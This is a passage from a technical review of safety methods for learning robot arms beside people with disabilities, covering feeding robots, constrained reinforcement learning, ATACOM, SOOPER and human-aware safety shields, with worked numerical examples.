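In the apple, banana and grape experiment, the robot missed on 17% to 25% of the attempts that counted, which was tolerable by the participants' standard. *Leveraging Post Hoc Context for Faster Learning in Bandit Settings* (Gordon, Roychowdhury and colleagues, 2020) reports a harder test, in which the robot had eight attempts at each of eight unfamiliar foods. LinUCB failed on an average of 27.7 of the 64 attempts, or 43%, which was too many by the same standard. The researchers then let the learner use the first 50 milliseconds of force readings after the fork touched the food, which show whether it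 is hard, soft or has a tough skin. Failures fell to 22, or 34%. The diner doesn't have to do anything extra, because the readings come from attempts the robot makes anyway.

A longer list of movements helps with difficult foods but gives the learner more to try. In 2023, Gordon and colleagues derived eleven movements from recordings of nine people picking up 13 kinds of food. For every test food except a single spinach leaf, 13 of the 14, at least one movement worked at least nine times out of ten. One movement, a cutting motion, did not work well on any of the foods. LinUCB took up to 13 attempts per food to find a good enough movement, at about a minute each. The researchers argue that several new foods would fit into a 30-minute meal. Three foods that each took 13 attempts would take about 39 minutes, though many of the attempts would succeed and the user would be eating during that time.

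### Asking the diner

The person being fed often knows how to pick up a slice of banana. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) adds a seventh option to the arm's six fork movements: asking the user which one to use. Answering questions is a burden, so the method, LinUCB-QG, asks only when the likely benefit outweighs the predicted annoyance.

It works with predicted success, so here a higher number is better. The robot takes a hopeful estimate for its second choice, subtracts a gloomy estimate for its first choice, and asks if the gap is large enough:

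G = (s₂ + m₂) − (s₁ − m₁); ask if G > w × predicted burden

The s terms are predicted success rates, the m terms are margins of uncertainty, and w sets how much the burden counts. If the first choice has a predicted success of 0.60 with a margin of 0.10, and the second has 0.50 with a margin of 0.15, G is (0.50 + 0.15) − (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.15. The robot asks for help when the weighted burden is below 0.15.

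To predict the burden, Banerjee and colleagues ran an online study in which people answered a robot's questions, often while busy with another task. The participants were 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. The researchers then tested three methods on a real arm with 18 people who had no mobility limitations and a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis. Each plate held banana, carrot and cantaloupe, and the robot had up to three attempts at each.

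| Method | Attempts that worked | Foods picked up, out of 3 | Questions per plate | Mental burden afterwards (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, never asks | 38% | 2.00 | 0 | 1.24 |
| LinUCB-QG, asks when unsure | 68% | 2.53 | 1.74 | 2.26 |
| Always asks | 87% | 2.68 | 3 | 3.03 |

In most trials, LinUCB-QG asked about the banana and handled the other two foods without help. By asking fewer than two questions per plate, it avoided about half of the failures to pick up a food. This is worthwhile for a user who cannot move away, because the fork does not have to move for the robot to ask a question. But the user has to answer, which may be hard with a full mouth or impaired speech. The method also assumes that the user's answer is the best one, which is reasonable for fruit but less so for a jammed drawer.

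In the team's simulations, LinUCB-QG asked about 87% of the foods when the burden estimates came from people without limitations. When they came from people with limitations and the therapists, who had found the questions more tiring, it asked about only 33%, and its success rate per attempt fell from 67% to 34%. Disabled users would therefore face fewer questions but more trial and error. Yet the participant with multiple sclerosis reported little burden under any method, perhaps because people who ask for help every day are used to such exchanges. One person's experience cannot settle how burdensome the questions are, but the designers could let each user choose how often the robot asks.

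### Feeding robots in homes, 2025 and 2026

Feeding robots have since reached homes, but none appears to keep exploring ways to pick up food with the fork during real meals there. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, 2025) describes a system for whole meals outside the laboratory. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), such trials have taken place in homes, offices and cafeterias, but designing a system that suits both social meals and individual users remains an open challenge. *WAFFLE* (2025) uses a learned model to decide when to offer the next bite, but the model was trained before deployment, on data from 14 people without motor impairments. The user then sets a threshold for how assertive the robot should be.

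Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of meals at home. They tested their system, FEAST, over five days with two users who had helped design it. One has multiple sclerosis, and the other has a spinal cord injury and very little head movement. Users can change how FEAST behaves with requests such as "Feed me as fast as you can". A large language model translates each request into new settings, and a separate check rejects any value outside a fixed range. Speed, for example, can only be low, medium or high. The only steps the model can add to a routine are a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retreat from a position the researchers have tested.

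Here the user does the trial and error. One participant asked to confirm the end of each sip with a button, and the language model also applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper. The participant noticed, asked the system about its settings and corrected them over several more requests. The same person later set a timer to 100 seconds at a social meal and found it too short. The results of these experiments were uncertain, but the person they affected chose each one and could reverse it.

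FEAST picked up food successfully 89% of the time on average, without exploring. That is above Gordon's 80% target for daily use, so an exploring arm would have little left to gain on ordinary meals. Researchers still had to step in 18 times over six meals, mostly for hardware and network faults, and one of them always had an emergency stop button within reach. Jenamani and colleagues leave long-term learning of a user's preferences to future work. One participant asked for something similar, a system that would suggest settings for a new situation so that the user would not have to start from scratch.

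## An arm that learns beside a person under constraints

The feeding arm was fairly safe because engineers had designed all six of its movements. An arm that has to discover new movements beside a person, such as the twist that frees a stuck drawer, needs a more general restriction. Constrained RL provides one by requiring the learner to keep a measure of harm below a limit while it maximizes a separate reward.

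### A reward and a limit

The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes an RL task by its states, its actions, its rewards and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A CMDP adds a cost for harm and a limit d. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state the goal as finding the policy π that solves this problem:

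maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the expected total reward of an episode, and J_c is its expected total cost. For the arm on the wheelchair, engineers might set the cost to 1 for each harmful contact with the user and 0 otherwise. J_c is then the average number of harmful contacts per episode. Because this cost is separate from the reward, the robot cannot make up for bruising someone by opening more drawers.

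The most common way to solve the problem turns the limit into a price, λ, called the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training adjusts the policy to raise L, measures the cost, and then updates the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

η sets the size of the update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint, which rises when the cost is over budget and can fall when the policy is safely under it.

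Suppose opening a drawer earns a reward of 1 and each harmful contact carries a penalty of λ = 5. A rougher pull opens the drawer 10 percentage points more often but adds 0.01 harmful contacts per episode. It raises the expected reward by 0.10 and the expected penalty by 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, so the arm learns to use it. If the arm now averages 0.03 harmful contacts per episode against a limit of 0.01, and the step size η is 100, each update raises λ by 100 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 2. After five such updates, λ is 15 and the rougher pull's added penalty is 0.15, which exceeds its 0.10 gain, so the arm learns to stop using it.

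The penalty for harm rises only after the arm has already hurt someone too often. It also tends to rise too far and then fall too far, because the update keeps adding up past errors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that these swings cause violations of the safety limit during training. They reduced the swings by making the penalty also respond to the current error and to how fast the rate of harm is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another way to reduce them. Both methods were tested only in simulation. In a home, each upswing in the rate of harm would mean a series of injuries.

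### What an average permits

A limit of 0.01 harmful contacts per episode allows 10 such contacts over 1,000 episodes, or 20 days for a robot that practises 50 times a day. The limit does not restrict how the contacts are spread, so all 10 could happen in one afternoon.

A low average cost can hide rare, much higher costs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that one method tested on a simulated driving task had an average cost of only 1.02 during training. At least 90% of the results were zero, but the worst 1% were 39 or more.

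The definition used by Wendl and colleagues also discounts later costs, just as RL discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a contact ten seconds into an episode counts for about 37% of a contact at the start (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The later contact hurts the person just as much, so anyone using this definition around people should leave the discount out of the cost.

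The alternative is to constrain every moment:

k(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t

Here k is a function of the state that becomes positive when the robot does something forbidden, such as coming too close to the user. Constraining k at every step is much closer to what someone who cannot move away needs than limiting violations on average. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that methods based on average limits cannot enforce safety at every step, and guarantee it only once training has converged. Some researchers try to address this by learning a separate penalty weight for each state, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training these weights stably as an open challenge.

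Testing cannot easily make up for a missing guarantee. If every episode has the same chance p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 harmless episodes, one can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 harmless episodes, or 600 days at fifty a day.

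The rule also assumes that p stays the same, but a learning robot keeps changing its policy. Three hundred harmless episodes with last month's policy are weak evidence that today's is safe. A robot that learns beside a person therefore needs both a good record and a reason why each movement is safe.

### Removing the motion towards the person

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes a robot that learned to deliver a cup of water with a person in its workspace. The robot, TIAGo, has an arm on a wheeled base. It had to hold the cup upright and keep clear of the person, and it explored only along directions that respected these constraints. The method is called ATACOM, for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, worked out its theory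 in detail. (They are a different team from the one that tested the Power Knee.)

The method is easiest to follow in two dimensions. For example, seen from above, a gripper must stay at least 30 centimetres from a woman's shoulder.

1. Engineers write the constraint as k = 0.30 − distance, which is zero or less as long as the gripper is far enough away.
2. The program adds a slack variable μ, which is never negative, so that k + μ = 0. Here μ is simply the spare distance: 5 centimetres if the gripper is 35 centimetres away.
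3. All combinations of gripper position and spare distance that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. In this example it is a cone around the shoulder that starts at height zero on the 30-centimetre circle and rises with distance.
4. At the gripper's current point on the surface, the program finds the directions that run along the surface instead of leaving it. These directions make up the tangent space.
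5. The policy chooses how far to move along those directions. Even a random choice then produces a permitted motion.

Suppose the policy picks a random velocity of 0.20 metres per second straight at the shoulder and 0.10 sideways. If n is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the shoulder to the gripper, the velocity at the boundary becomes

v_safe = v − (v · n)n

With n = (1, 0) and v = (−0.20, 0.10), v · n is −0.20 and v_safe is (0, 0.10), so the gripper slides past the shoulder without getting closer.

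The change does not happen abruptly at the boundary. ATACOM makes the spare distance harder to use up as it shrinks, through a function such as α(μ) = e^(βμ) − 1. In this example, the motion towards the person is multiplied by α/√(1 + α²). With β = 10 per metre, that gives the following speeds:

| Spare distance | Share of the approach speed that remains | Speed towards the shoulder | Sideways speed |
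|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 99% | 0.20 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 5 cm | 54% | 0.11 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 1 cm | 10% | 0.02 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 0 cm | 0% | 0 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

The full command has two more parts:

command = −J⁺ψ − K J⁺c + B u

B holds the permitted directions and u is the policy's choice among them. J describes how the commands change the constraint, and its pseudoinverse J⁺ converts a desired change in the constraint back into a command. The term with ψ compensates for movement that the robot did not cause. If the gripper is at the boundary and the woman leans towards it at 0.10 metres per second, it backs away at the same speed. The term with c = k + μ pulls the robot back if it has strayed off the surface, for example because the computer updates the command only a limited number of times a second. K sets how strongly it pulls.

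A single point cannot represent the shape of a real body, so for the cup task the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the distance from any point to the body's surface, called a signed distance function, and built the constraint from that. The learner needs no modification, since ATACOM only changes what its actions mean. By contrast, a shield lets the learner propose any action and replaces those it cannot verify as safe.

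### What the robot learned and where

The physical robot did not practise beside anyone. According to Liu and colleagues, policies in earlier work on ATACOM ran on physical robots only after training. They report that the method let TIAGo hold the cup upright in a shared workspace without colliding with the person. This result supports using a trained policy near someone, but it gives little evidence about whether exploring there is safe.

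The method's claim to safety during on-site practice therefore rests on the mathematics and on later experiments without people.

### How the guarantee can fail

Liu and colleagues prove that a robot using ATACOM stays within its constraints if it starts within them, if its dynamics are known exactly, and if there is always a command that satisfies every constraint at once. They also prove a weaker result for imperfect models, that a bounded error leads to a bounded violation. In the shoulder example, if K is 10 per second and the error in the expected motion never exceeds 5 centimetres per second, the gripper can end up about half a centimetre (5/10) inside the 30-centimetre circle. The margin is easily large enough to cover that. But a sudden muscle spasm, common after a spinal cord injury, could move an arm much faster than the program expected.

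To see how much the estimate of people's movement matters, Liu and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a plane with moving obstacles. The robot succeeded if it reached its target in time without colliding. The results below are for two obstacles moving in circles, with 1,000 episodes per setting.

| Obstacles' top speed | Velocities known exactly | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles assumed to be still |
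|---|---|---|---|
| Half the robot's | 100% | 99% | 87% |
| Equal to the robot's | 100% | 95% | 87% |
| 1.5 times the robot's | 98% | 92% | 84% |

With ten fast obstacles, the three success rates fell to 87%, 58% and 24%. Faster obstacles can catch the robot as it backs away, and several together can leave it no safe way to go. An assistive arm is at risk of having no safe way to go because it works in a tight space between the user's torso, thighs, tray and armrests. The proof holds only when the number of constraints at their boundary at one time is no greater than the number of independent commands the robot has. For an arm with seven joints, the limit is seven constraints, and a joint at the end of its range counts as one.

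In a simulated air hockey task, the arm generally violated more constraints when the program overestimated how fast it could move, because the program then relied on evasive movements that the motors could not make. Underestimating the speed was generally safer, but the arm played worse. A manufacturer could set the assumed speed below the real one and keep it below as the motors wear. Even with the correct speed, 0.1% of training episodes broke a constraint, mainly because the controller updated only 50 times a second and did not follow its commands perfectly.

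Near the boundary, the original method slows the arm's retreat as well as its approach, which is another drawback for a user who cannot move away. One centimetre from the limit in the shoulder example, it would also cut a command to withdraw from 0.20 metres per second to 0.02. Magliano and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for a robot to move away from a nearby constraint. Their version slows only actions that would bring the robot closer. This seems clearly better for an arm beside a person, but they have tested it only in simulation.

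The distance model is probably the weakest part in a home. It covers only what its designers included, and it may miss a hand under a blanket or a ventilator hose hanging outside the modelled body. Even a perfect distance model only keeps the robot itself away from the person, so the robot could still spill a drink without violating the distance constraint.

### Learning on a physical arm

Liu and colleagues let a physical arm learn with ATACOM at an air hockey table with no human opponent. A policy trained in simulation scored on 87% of its shots in simulation but only 12% on the real table, where the puck and the arm behaved differently. The arm then practised for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each shot. Its success rate rose to 71%, and the largest constraint violation in the regular evaluations stayed close to zero.

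This is strong evidence that an arm can learn a fast task without breaking fixed limits. The constraints kept its joints within range and its hand, elbow and shoulder clear of the table. They involved only the robot and a table that never moves, which is the easy case for this method. The arm also scored less often after 500 episodes than when it started, before it improved. In a home, safe practice could still mean some weeks of poorer help.

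### Starting from a policy known to be safe

ATACOM needs a model of the robot but no safe policy to start from. Wendl and colleagues make the opposite choice. Their method, SOOPER, can learn how the robot moves, but someone must supply a policy that already respects the cost limit, even if it does the task badly. SOOPER lets a second, more ambitious policy act as long as this condition holds:

cost so far + pessimistic forecast < d

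The forecast covers the proposed action and what would follow if the safe policy then took over. It comes from several neural networks trained on the robot's own data, and SOOPER raises it where their predictions differ. Suppose the limit on safety cost is 10 and the episode has already accumulated 4. If the networks predict a further 3 and the differences between their predictions add 2, the total is 9 and the robot may explore. In a less familiar state, those differences might add 5, bringing the total to 12, so the safe policy takes over. As the robot collects more data, the predictions match more often and it can explore further. The ambitious policy trains mostly in a world model.

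Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes that the safe policy is safe from any state in which it might have to take over, and that the robot's movement and the cost change smoothly, with known bounds. Both assumptions are reasonable for an arm moving through free air, but harder to defend once the arm touches someone, because moving one millimetre can raise the force from zero to painful. If the arm is already pressing the user's wrist against the tray, it is not obvious what a safe policy would do next.

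The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The safe policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car learned to get about twice the reward of that policy while keeping its measured cost within the limit.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a program that keeps several models of how the robot might behave and accepts a policy only if its predicted cost is within the limit in every model. Suppose the limit is 1 and five models predict costs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 for a new way of pulling the drawer. The average, 0.6, is within the limit, but the program rejects the pull because the fifth prediction exceeds it. The program also requires each episode to be informative enough, so the robot explores deliberately only when the policy it expects to perform best would teach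 it too little.

Vignola and colleagues also tested this on a race car. A safe but mediocre policy first drove it for 25,000 recorded steps, about seven minutes at 60 steps a second. The car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three repetitions. It improved on its starting policy and kept its cost within the limit, while a version that relied on the models' average prediction had higher costs. The guarantee, however, applies to a version built on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that becomes too slow with this much data. They say it does not cover the neural-network version used on the car.

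The cost in this test was the energy lost in collisions, and the limit was set at 15 to allow minor bumps against the tyres. A car can therefore hit things while learning and still count as safe throughout. A limit of zero would not fix this, because both teams' proofs require a policy with an expected cost strictly below the limit, and a cost cannot be negative. Both teams leave guarantees for individual states to future work. They also rely on a reset after every episode, so in a home someone would have to close the drawer each time.

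### When the task requires touch

A robot that must keep a minimum distance from a person's body cannot wipe a face or lift a weak arm. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to take small objects from a person's open palm, where some contact is unavoidable. The reward function added points for gentle contact and subtracted them for forces above 50 newtons, which they took as the threshold of discomfort.

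In simulation, an arm rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded the threshold in 52% of attempts. With the full reward, which also penalized abrupt changes of motion, it exceeded the threshold in 0.2% and succeeded in about 87%. A Lagrangian method succeeded in only 56% and another constrained method in 33%, so a separate constraint is not necessarily better than a well-chosen penalty. However, choosing the penalty took several rounds of training with different weights, and some of the rejected versions hit the hand hard, so that search should be done in a simulator.

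The researchers then froze the policy, added a filter that limits the arm's kinetic energy, and tested it in 360 handovers with 12 people. The force stayed below 10 newtons every time. By the rule of three, the chance of exceeding 10 newtons in a similar handover is probably below about 0.8%. This is useful evidence about contact with people, but only for a frozen policy with a filter. The simulated hand used in training was a flat plate weighing half a kilogram, so the training did not cover a wrist trapped against an armrest.

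## A shield that stops the arm before it can reach a person

The energy filter in the handover trial is a simple kind of shield, a program that can override the learner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought the idea to RL. A shield works with any learning algorithm because it monitors only the learner's inputs and outputs. However, someone has to supply at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe, and for an arm beside a person, the answer depends on where the person might be a moment from now.

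*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a shield that lets the arm keep moving only while it could still stop before anyone could reach its path. To work this out, the shield uses a model that assumes a limit on how fast a human body can move. The person doesn't have to notice the arm, step back or press anything, so this approach looks well suited to a user who cannot move away.

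### How the shield checks a movement

Thumm and Althoff simulated an arm with six joints on a worktable. Every 200 milliseconds the learner proposes a goal, which can turn each joint by up to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). The shield plans an intended path to that goal with gentle acceleration. It then repeats the following check every 4 milliseconds:

1. It takes the next 4 milliseconds of the intended path and adds a failsafe path, which brakes the arm as hard as the manufacturer allows until it stands still. The arm brakes along the route it was already taking, so it does not swerve.
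2. It computes all the space the arm will sweep through before it stops.
3. It computes all the space the person's body could occupy in the same time if no joint moves faster than 2 metres per second, a speed taken from the machine-safety standard ISO 13855.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm follows the next 4 milliseconds of the intended path. If they do, the arm follows the failsafe path that the shield verified in the previous round.

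Engineers call this reachability analysis. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, describes it as computing the states a robot can reach while following a plan. Thumm and Althoff also compute a reachable set for the person. They enclose each part of the robot arm and the person's body in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly tell whether two capsules overlap. One check takes half a millisecond on average.

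The guarantee holds indefinitely by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. It begins a piece of the intended path only after the shield has verified a way to stop at the end of that piece. In the next round, either the shield verifies a further piece with its own way to stop, or the arm uses the stop it already has and returns to rest, which is again safe. The guarantee does not depend on which goals the learner proposes, so it also covers the start of training, when the learner picks its first 5,000 goals at random.

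How close the arm can work to a person depends on how quickly it can stop. For a joint turning at a steady speed v of at least 0.25 radians per second,

stopping time = v/a + a/j

Here a is the strongest braking, 10 rad/s², and j is the fastest rate at which braking can change, 400 rad/s³. From 1 radian per second, the arm needs 1/10 + 10/400 = 0.125 seconds to stop. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.25 metres in that time, so the shield must brake when a hand comes within about 25 centimetres of the arm's path, plus a small margin for measurement error and for the 4 milliseconds before braking starts.

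| Joint speed | Time to stop | Distance a hand could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 rad/s | 0.050 s | 10 cm |
| 0.5 rad/s | 0.075 s | 15 cm |
| 1 rad/s | 0.125 s | 25 cm |
| 2 rad/s (the arm's limit) | 0.225 s | 45 cm |

If the arm braked within the gentle limits of the intended path (2 rad/s² and 15 rad/s³), it would take 0.63 seconds to stop from 1 radian per second, and a hand could cover 1.27 metres in that time. The arm could then hardly move while anyone was at the table, so the method needs hard braking to be practical. But braking at 10 rad/s² decelerates a point 60 centimetres from the joint at 6 metres per second squared, which is more than half the strength of gravity and probably enough to throw tea out of a cup.

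Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such stops rarer by changing the learner's action before it triggers the failsafe. They report no safety violations and few interventions, including on a task with a human.

### Learning with and without the shield

Thumm and Althoff trained one learner with the shield and one without it, each for 6,000 simulated episodes of up to 20 seconds. In one experiment the arm had to reach random goals, and in the other the person blocked the direct path.

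| Result | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals: dangerous collisions | About 20% of episodes | None |
| Random goals: success by the end | About 65% | About 65% |
| Person in the way: dangerous collisions | Almost every episode in the first half of training, later about 25% | None |
| Person in the way: learned to reach the goal | No | Yes |

If the 20% rate held throughout training, the unshielded arm had about 1,200 dangerous collisions while learning to reach random goals. In this experiment, it learned slightly faster than the shielded arm.

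When the person stood in the way, the shield helped the arm learn. A collision ended the episode, so the unshielded arm rarely got far enough to discover a way around the person. The shielded arm stopped before reaching the person and could try another direction in the same episode. Thumm and Althoff also tried penalizing the unshielded arm heavily for collisions and letting it make decisions more often, but neither helped.

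All of this used one recording of a person walking up to the table and using a wrench. The researchers shifted the person's position by up to 20 centimetres and the start time by up to a second. A policy that learned to go around this person might not go around someone who moves differently. The safety result depends much less on the recording, because the proof covers any movement below 2 metres per second.

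The proof also remains valid after the learner retrains, because retraining does not change the shield. A record of harmless episodes under the old policy does not guarantee that the new policy is safe.

*CarryOn* (2026) describes a weaker shield, which uses geometric checks to keep learned policies from hitting things. In one test, a physical robot had to move a carrot past an obstacle that was absent from its training. It did this without contact in all 20 attempts with the shield and in none of the 20 without it. But 20 clean attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. In simulated tests of two other policies with the same shield, 17% and 26% of episodes still included a safety violation.

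### Knowing where the person is

The 2022 proof assumes that the system can measure every human joint's position to within a known error. A simulator supplies these positions, and a laboratory can use motion capture. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) points out that controllers of this kind assume a fixed, well-placed sensor, and that researchers usually test them in simulation or with a single arm in a laboratory. On a wheelchair, the sensor would move with the user and the arm would often block its view, and neither the shield nor ATACOM can protect a hand that the sensor misses.

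In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced the motion-capture markers with cameras. Their program predicts where each of the person's joints will be over the next fraction of a second and draws a sphere around each prediction. They used recorded movements to size the spheres so that each should contain its joint 99.99% of the time. The predicted space was typically 7.6 times smaller than under the 2-metres-per-second rule, so the arm should have to stop less often. In a test, a physical arm always stopped before the operator could reach it.

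They also estimated how often the system would approve a movement that then hit someone. With 99.999% confidence, the rate was at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about once in a million hours. This is just inside the usual target range for collaborative robots in industry, which has an upper limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The estimate assumes that the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of every hour, but someone with a robot arm mounted on her wheelchair could be in its path most of the time. If the risk grew in proportion, a person always in the path would face up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about a 7% chance of at least one over a year of eight-hour days.

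The researchers also left out test movements faster than 2 metres per second, assumed that only one person was present, and had no backup channel in case the camera system failed. A strong spasm might exceed that speed, and a carer leaning in to adjust a cushion would break the one-person assumption. The statistical guarantee applies only to people who move like those in the recordings, so engineers would have to recalibrate the system for someone with unusual posture and movements.

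A robot could also experiment to learn how a person reacts. Pandya and Liu (2022) simulated this in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, using a safety filter to keep the robot and the human apart. The filter is designed to work with at least 99.7% probability if the robot has correctly estimated its uncertainty about the human. That is much weaker than a worst-case guarantee, and a robot that has practised around people who step aside may predict that everyone will. Thumm and Althoff's shield is better for someone who cannot step aside, because it does not depend on the person moving.

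### When stopping is not enough

Thumm and Althoff count a collision as safe if the arm has already stopped. About 10% of the shielded episodes with random goals ended with the simulated person walking into the stationary arm. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the goal.

A worker who walks into a stationary arm can step back, but the woman in the wheelchair might have a spasm that wedges her wrist under the gripper and be unable to pull it out. The shield would then keep the arm where it is, because her capsule and the arm's already overlap and every movement fails the check, even one that would lift the gripper off her wrist. She would have to wait for someone to release her. An arm that stops with a cup of hot tea above her lap also counts as safe, although its grip may loosen or her knee may jerk up and hit the cup.

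Engineers could add an exception that lets the arm back away slowly from contact. They would need to make sure that backing away from her wrist did not push the arm's elbow into her chest.

Like a minimum distance, the rule against touching her while moving prevents the arm from doing much of what she needs it for. It can fetch her socks, but it cannot put them on her feet or feed her.

In *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (2021), Li, Figueroa and colleagues present a motion planner for a robot that helps people dress. The gripper has to stay close to the person's arm because a garment's armhole is small, so a planner that treats every contact as unsafe may freeze. They therefore define a motion as safe if it either avoids a collision or keeps the impact harmless. Their guarantee holds with high probability under uncertainty about how the person will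 move. They tested the planner in simulation and on a real dressing task.

### Shields that permit gentle contact

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extended the 2022 shield in a similar way. The new version, SARA shield, still computes where the arm and the person could be. If they might touch, the arm may keep moving as long as its kinetic energy is below a limit for the body part it could hit. For a blunt surface, the limit is 1.6 joules at the chest, 0.49 at the hand and 0.11 at the face.

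Kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is the mass that effectively takes part in the impact. In one of the team's tests, this mass was 4.3 kilograms. An arm with that effective mass could touch a hand at up to about 0.48 metres per second and a face at up to about 0.23.

The shield also checks whether the body part could be trapped. This can happen if the body part can reach both the robot's arm and a fixed surface, the gap between them is no wider than the body part, and some point on the arm is moving towards the surface. For sharp shapes, the energy limit is much lower if the body part could be trapped. The limit for a hard edge against a hand is 0.375 joules if the hand can move freely and 0.02 joules if it is trapped, which lowers the permitted speed from about 0.42 to 0.10 metres per second.

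To measure how much this slows the arm, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They then simulated an arm moving back and forth among the recorded people.

| Safety rule | Share of its unrestricted path the arm completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Stop before anyone can reach the arm (the 2022 rule) | 59.2% |
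| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The results were similar when someone worked beside a physical arm, with 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for the 2022 rule. The arm repeated a set movement and was not learning. The researchers checked the contact limits by having the arm strike a measuring device and a pendulum instead of people, and no reading exceeded its limit.

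The 82.3% figure is probably the better guide for a wheelchair user. Her back is against the seat, her head may be against a headrest, and her forearms lie on armrests or a tray, so most contacts could trap part of her body. 82.3% is still a good result compared with the 2022 rule. However, the shield needs a map of every surface that could trap her. The method treats these surfaces as fixed, like walls and tables, but a wheelchair tray swings aside and a bed goes up and down.

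SARA shield also assumes that the person will not actively move into a painful contact, which someone with spasms cannot guarantee. If the arm approaches at 0.2 metres per second and the person's hand jerks towards it at 1 metre per second, they meet at 1.2 metres per second. The energy available in an impact grows with the square of that speed, so it is 36 times what it would be if the hand stayed still.

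The low limit for the face is a particular problem for feeding. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) used SARA's limits to check a robot working in a factory. The robot's energy peaked at 0.295 joules, about 60% of the limit for a hand but nearly three times the limit for a face. The engineers kept the robot below 1.2 metres, under average head height, so that it was unlikely to touch anyone's face. A feeding arm has to go to the face, so it would have to move more slowly there.

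The best evidence from contact with people is still the handover trial by Mulkana and colleagues. Their shield capped the energy at 0.30 joules, which gives a top speed of about 0.80 metres per second for the effective mass they used, 0.93 kilograms. The peak force was under 7 newtons in 95% of handovers.

The researchers had told the participants, who were all healthy, to be cautious, and some made small adjustments by hand to complete the pick-up. These adjustments made up for the arm's inaccuracy. In 30 separate reaching tests, it ended within a centimetre of its target only half the time. Mulkana and colleagues report that the adjustments did not affect the force readings. But a user who cannot move her hand could not make them, so the gripper would miss the object more often and might press on her fingers.

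*Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) describes a shield that limits only the energy of the arm's motion towards the person. The arm can therefore withdraw without hitting the limit, which is useful beside someone who is unable to move away. The shield also slows the arm less than a limit on all of its motion would. With a limit of 0.05 joules, the gripper reached 0.56 metres per second, compared with 0.14 when the same limit applied to motion in every direction. The researchers gave the program the direction of contact in advance, whereas a home robot would have to work it out for itself, often for several body parts at once.

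They also let the arm run into a soft object, once with the shield and once without. The shield lowered the peak force from 13.4 to 10.3 newtons, but a steady push of about 9 newtons remained in both trials. An energy limit controls how fast the arm is moving when it makes contact, but it doesn't prevent a steady push, because a motionless arm has no kinetic energy. SARA shield has the same limitation, so its designers added a force sensor and a separate program that reacts within 100 milliseconds of contact. Without a similar addition, an arm that came down on the user's wrist would land more gently but keep pressing.

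## Limits on force and workspace during practice

Engineers can cap the force the arm applies, which limits how hard it can keep pressing on something. They can also set a workspace limit, a fixed boundary that the gripper may not cross, so that it has fewer things to press against. Much recent reinforcement learning on physical arms relies on these limits, which need neither a camera nor a model of how people move.

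### Rules drawn from one demonstration

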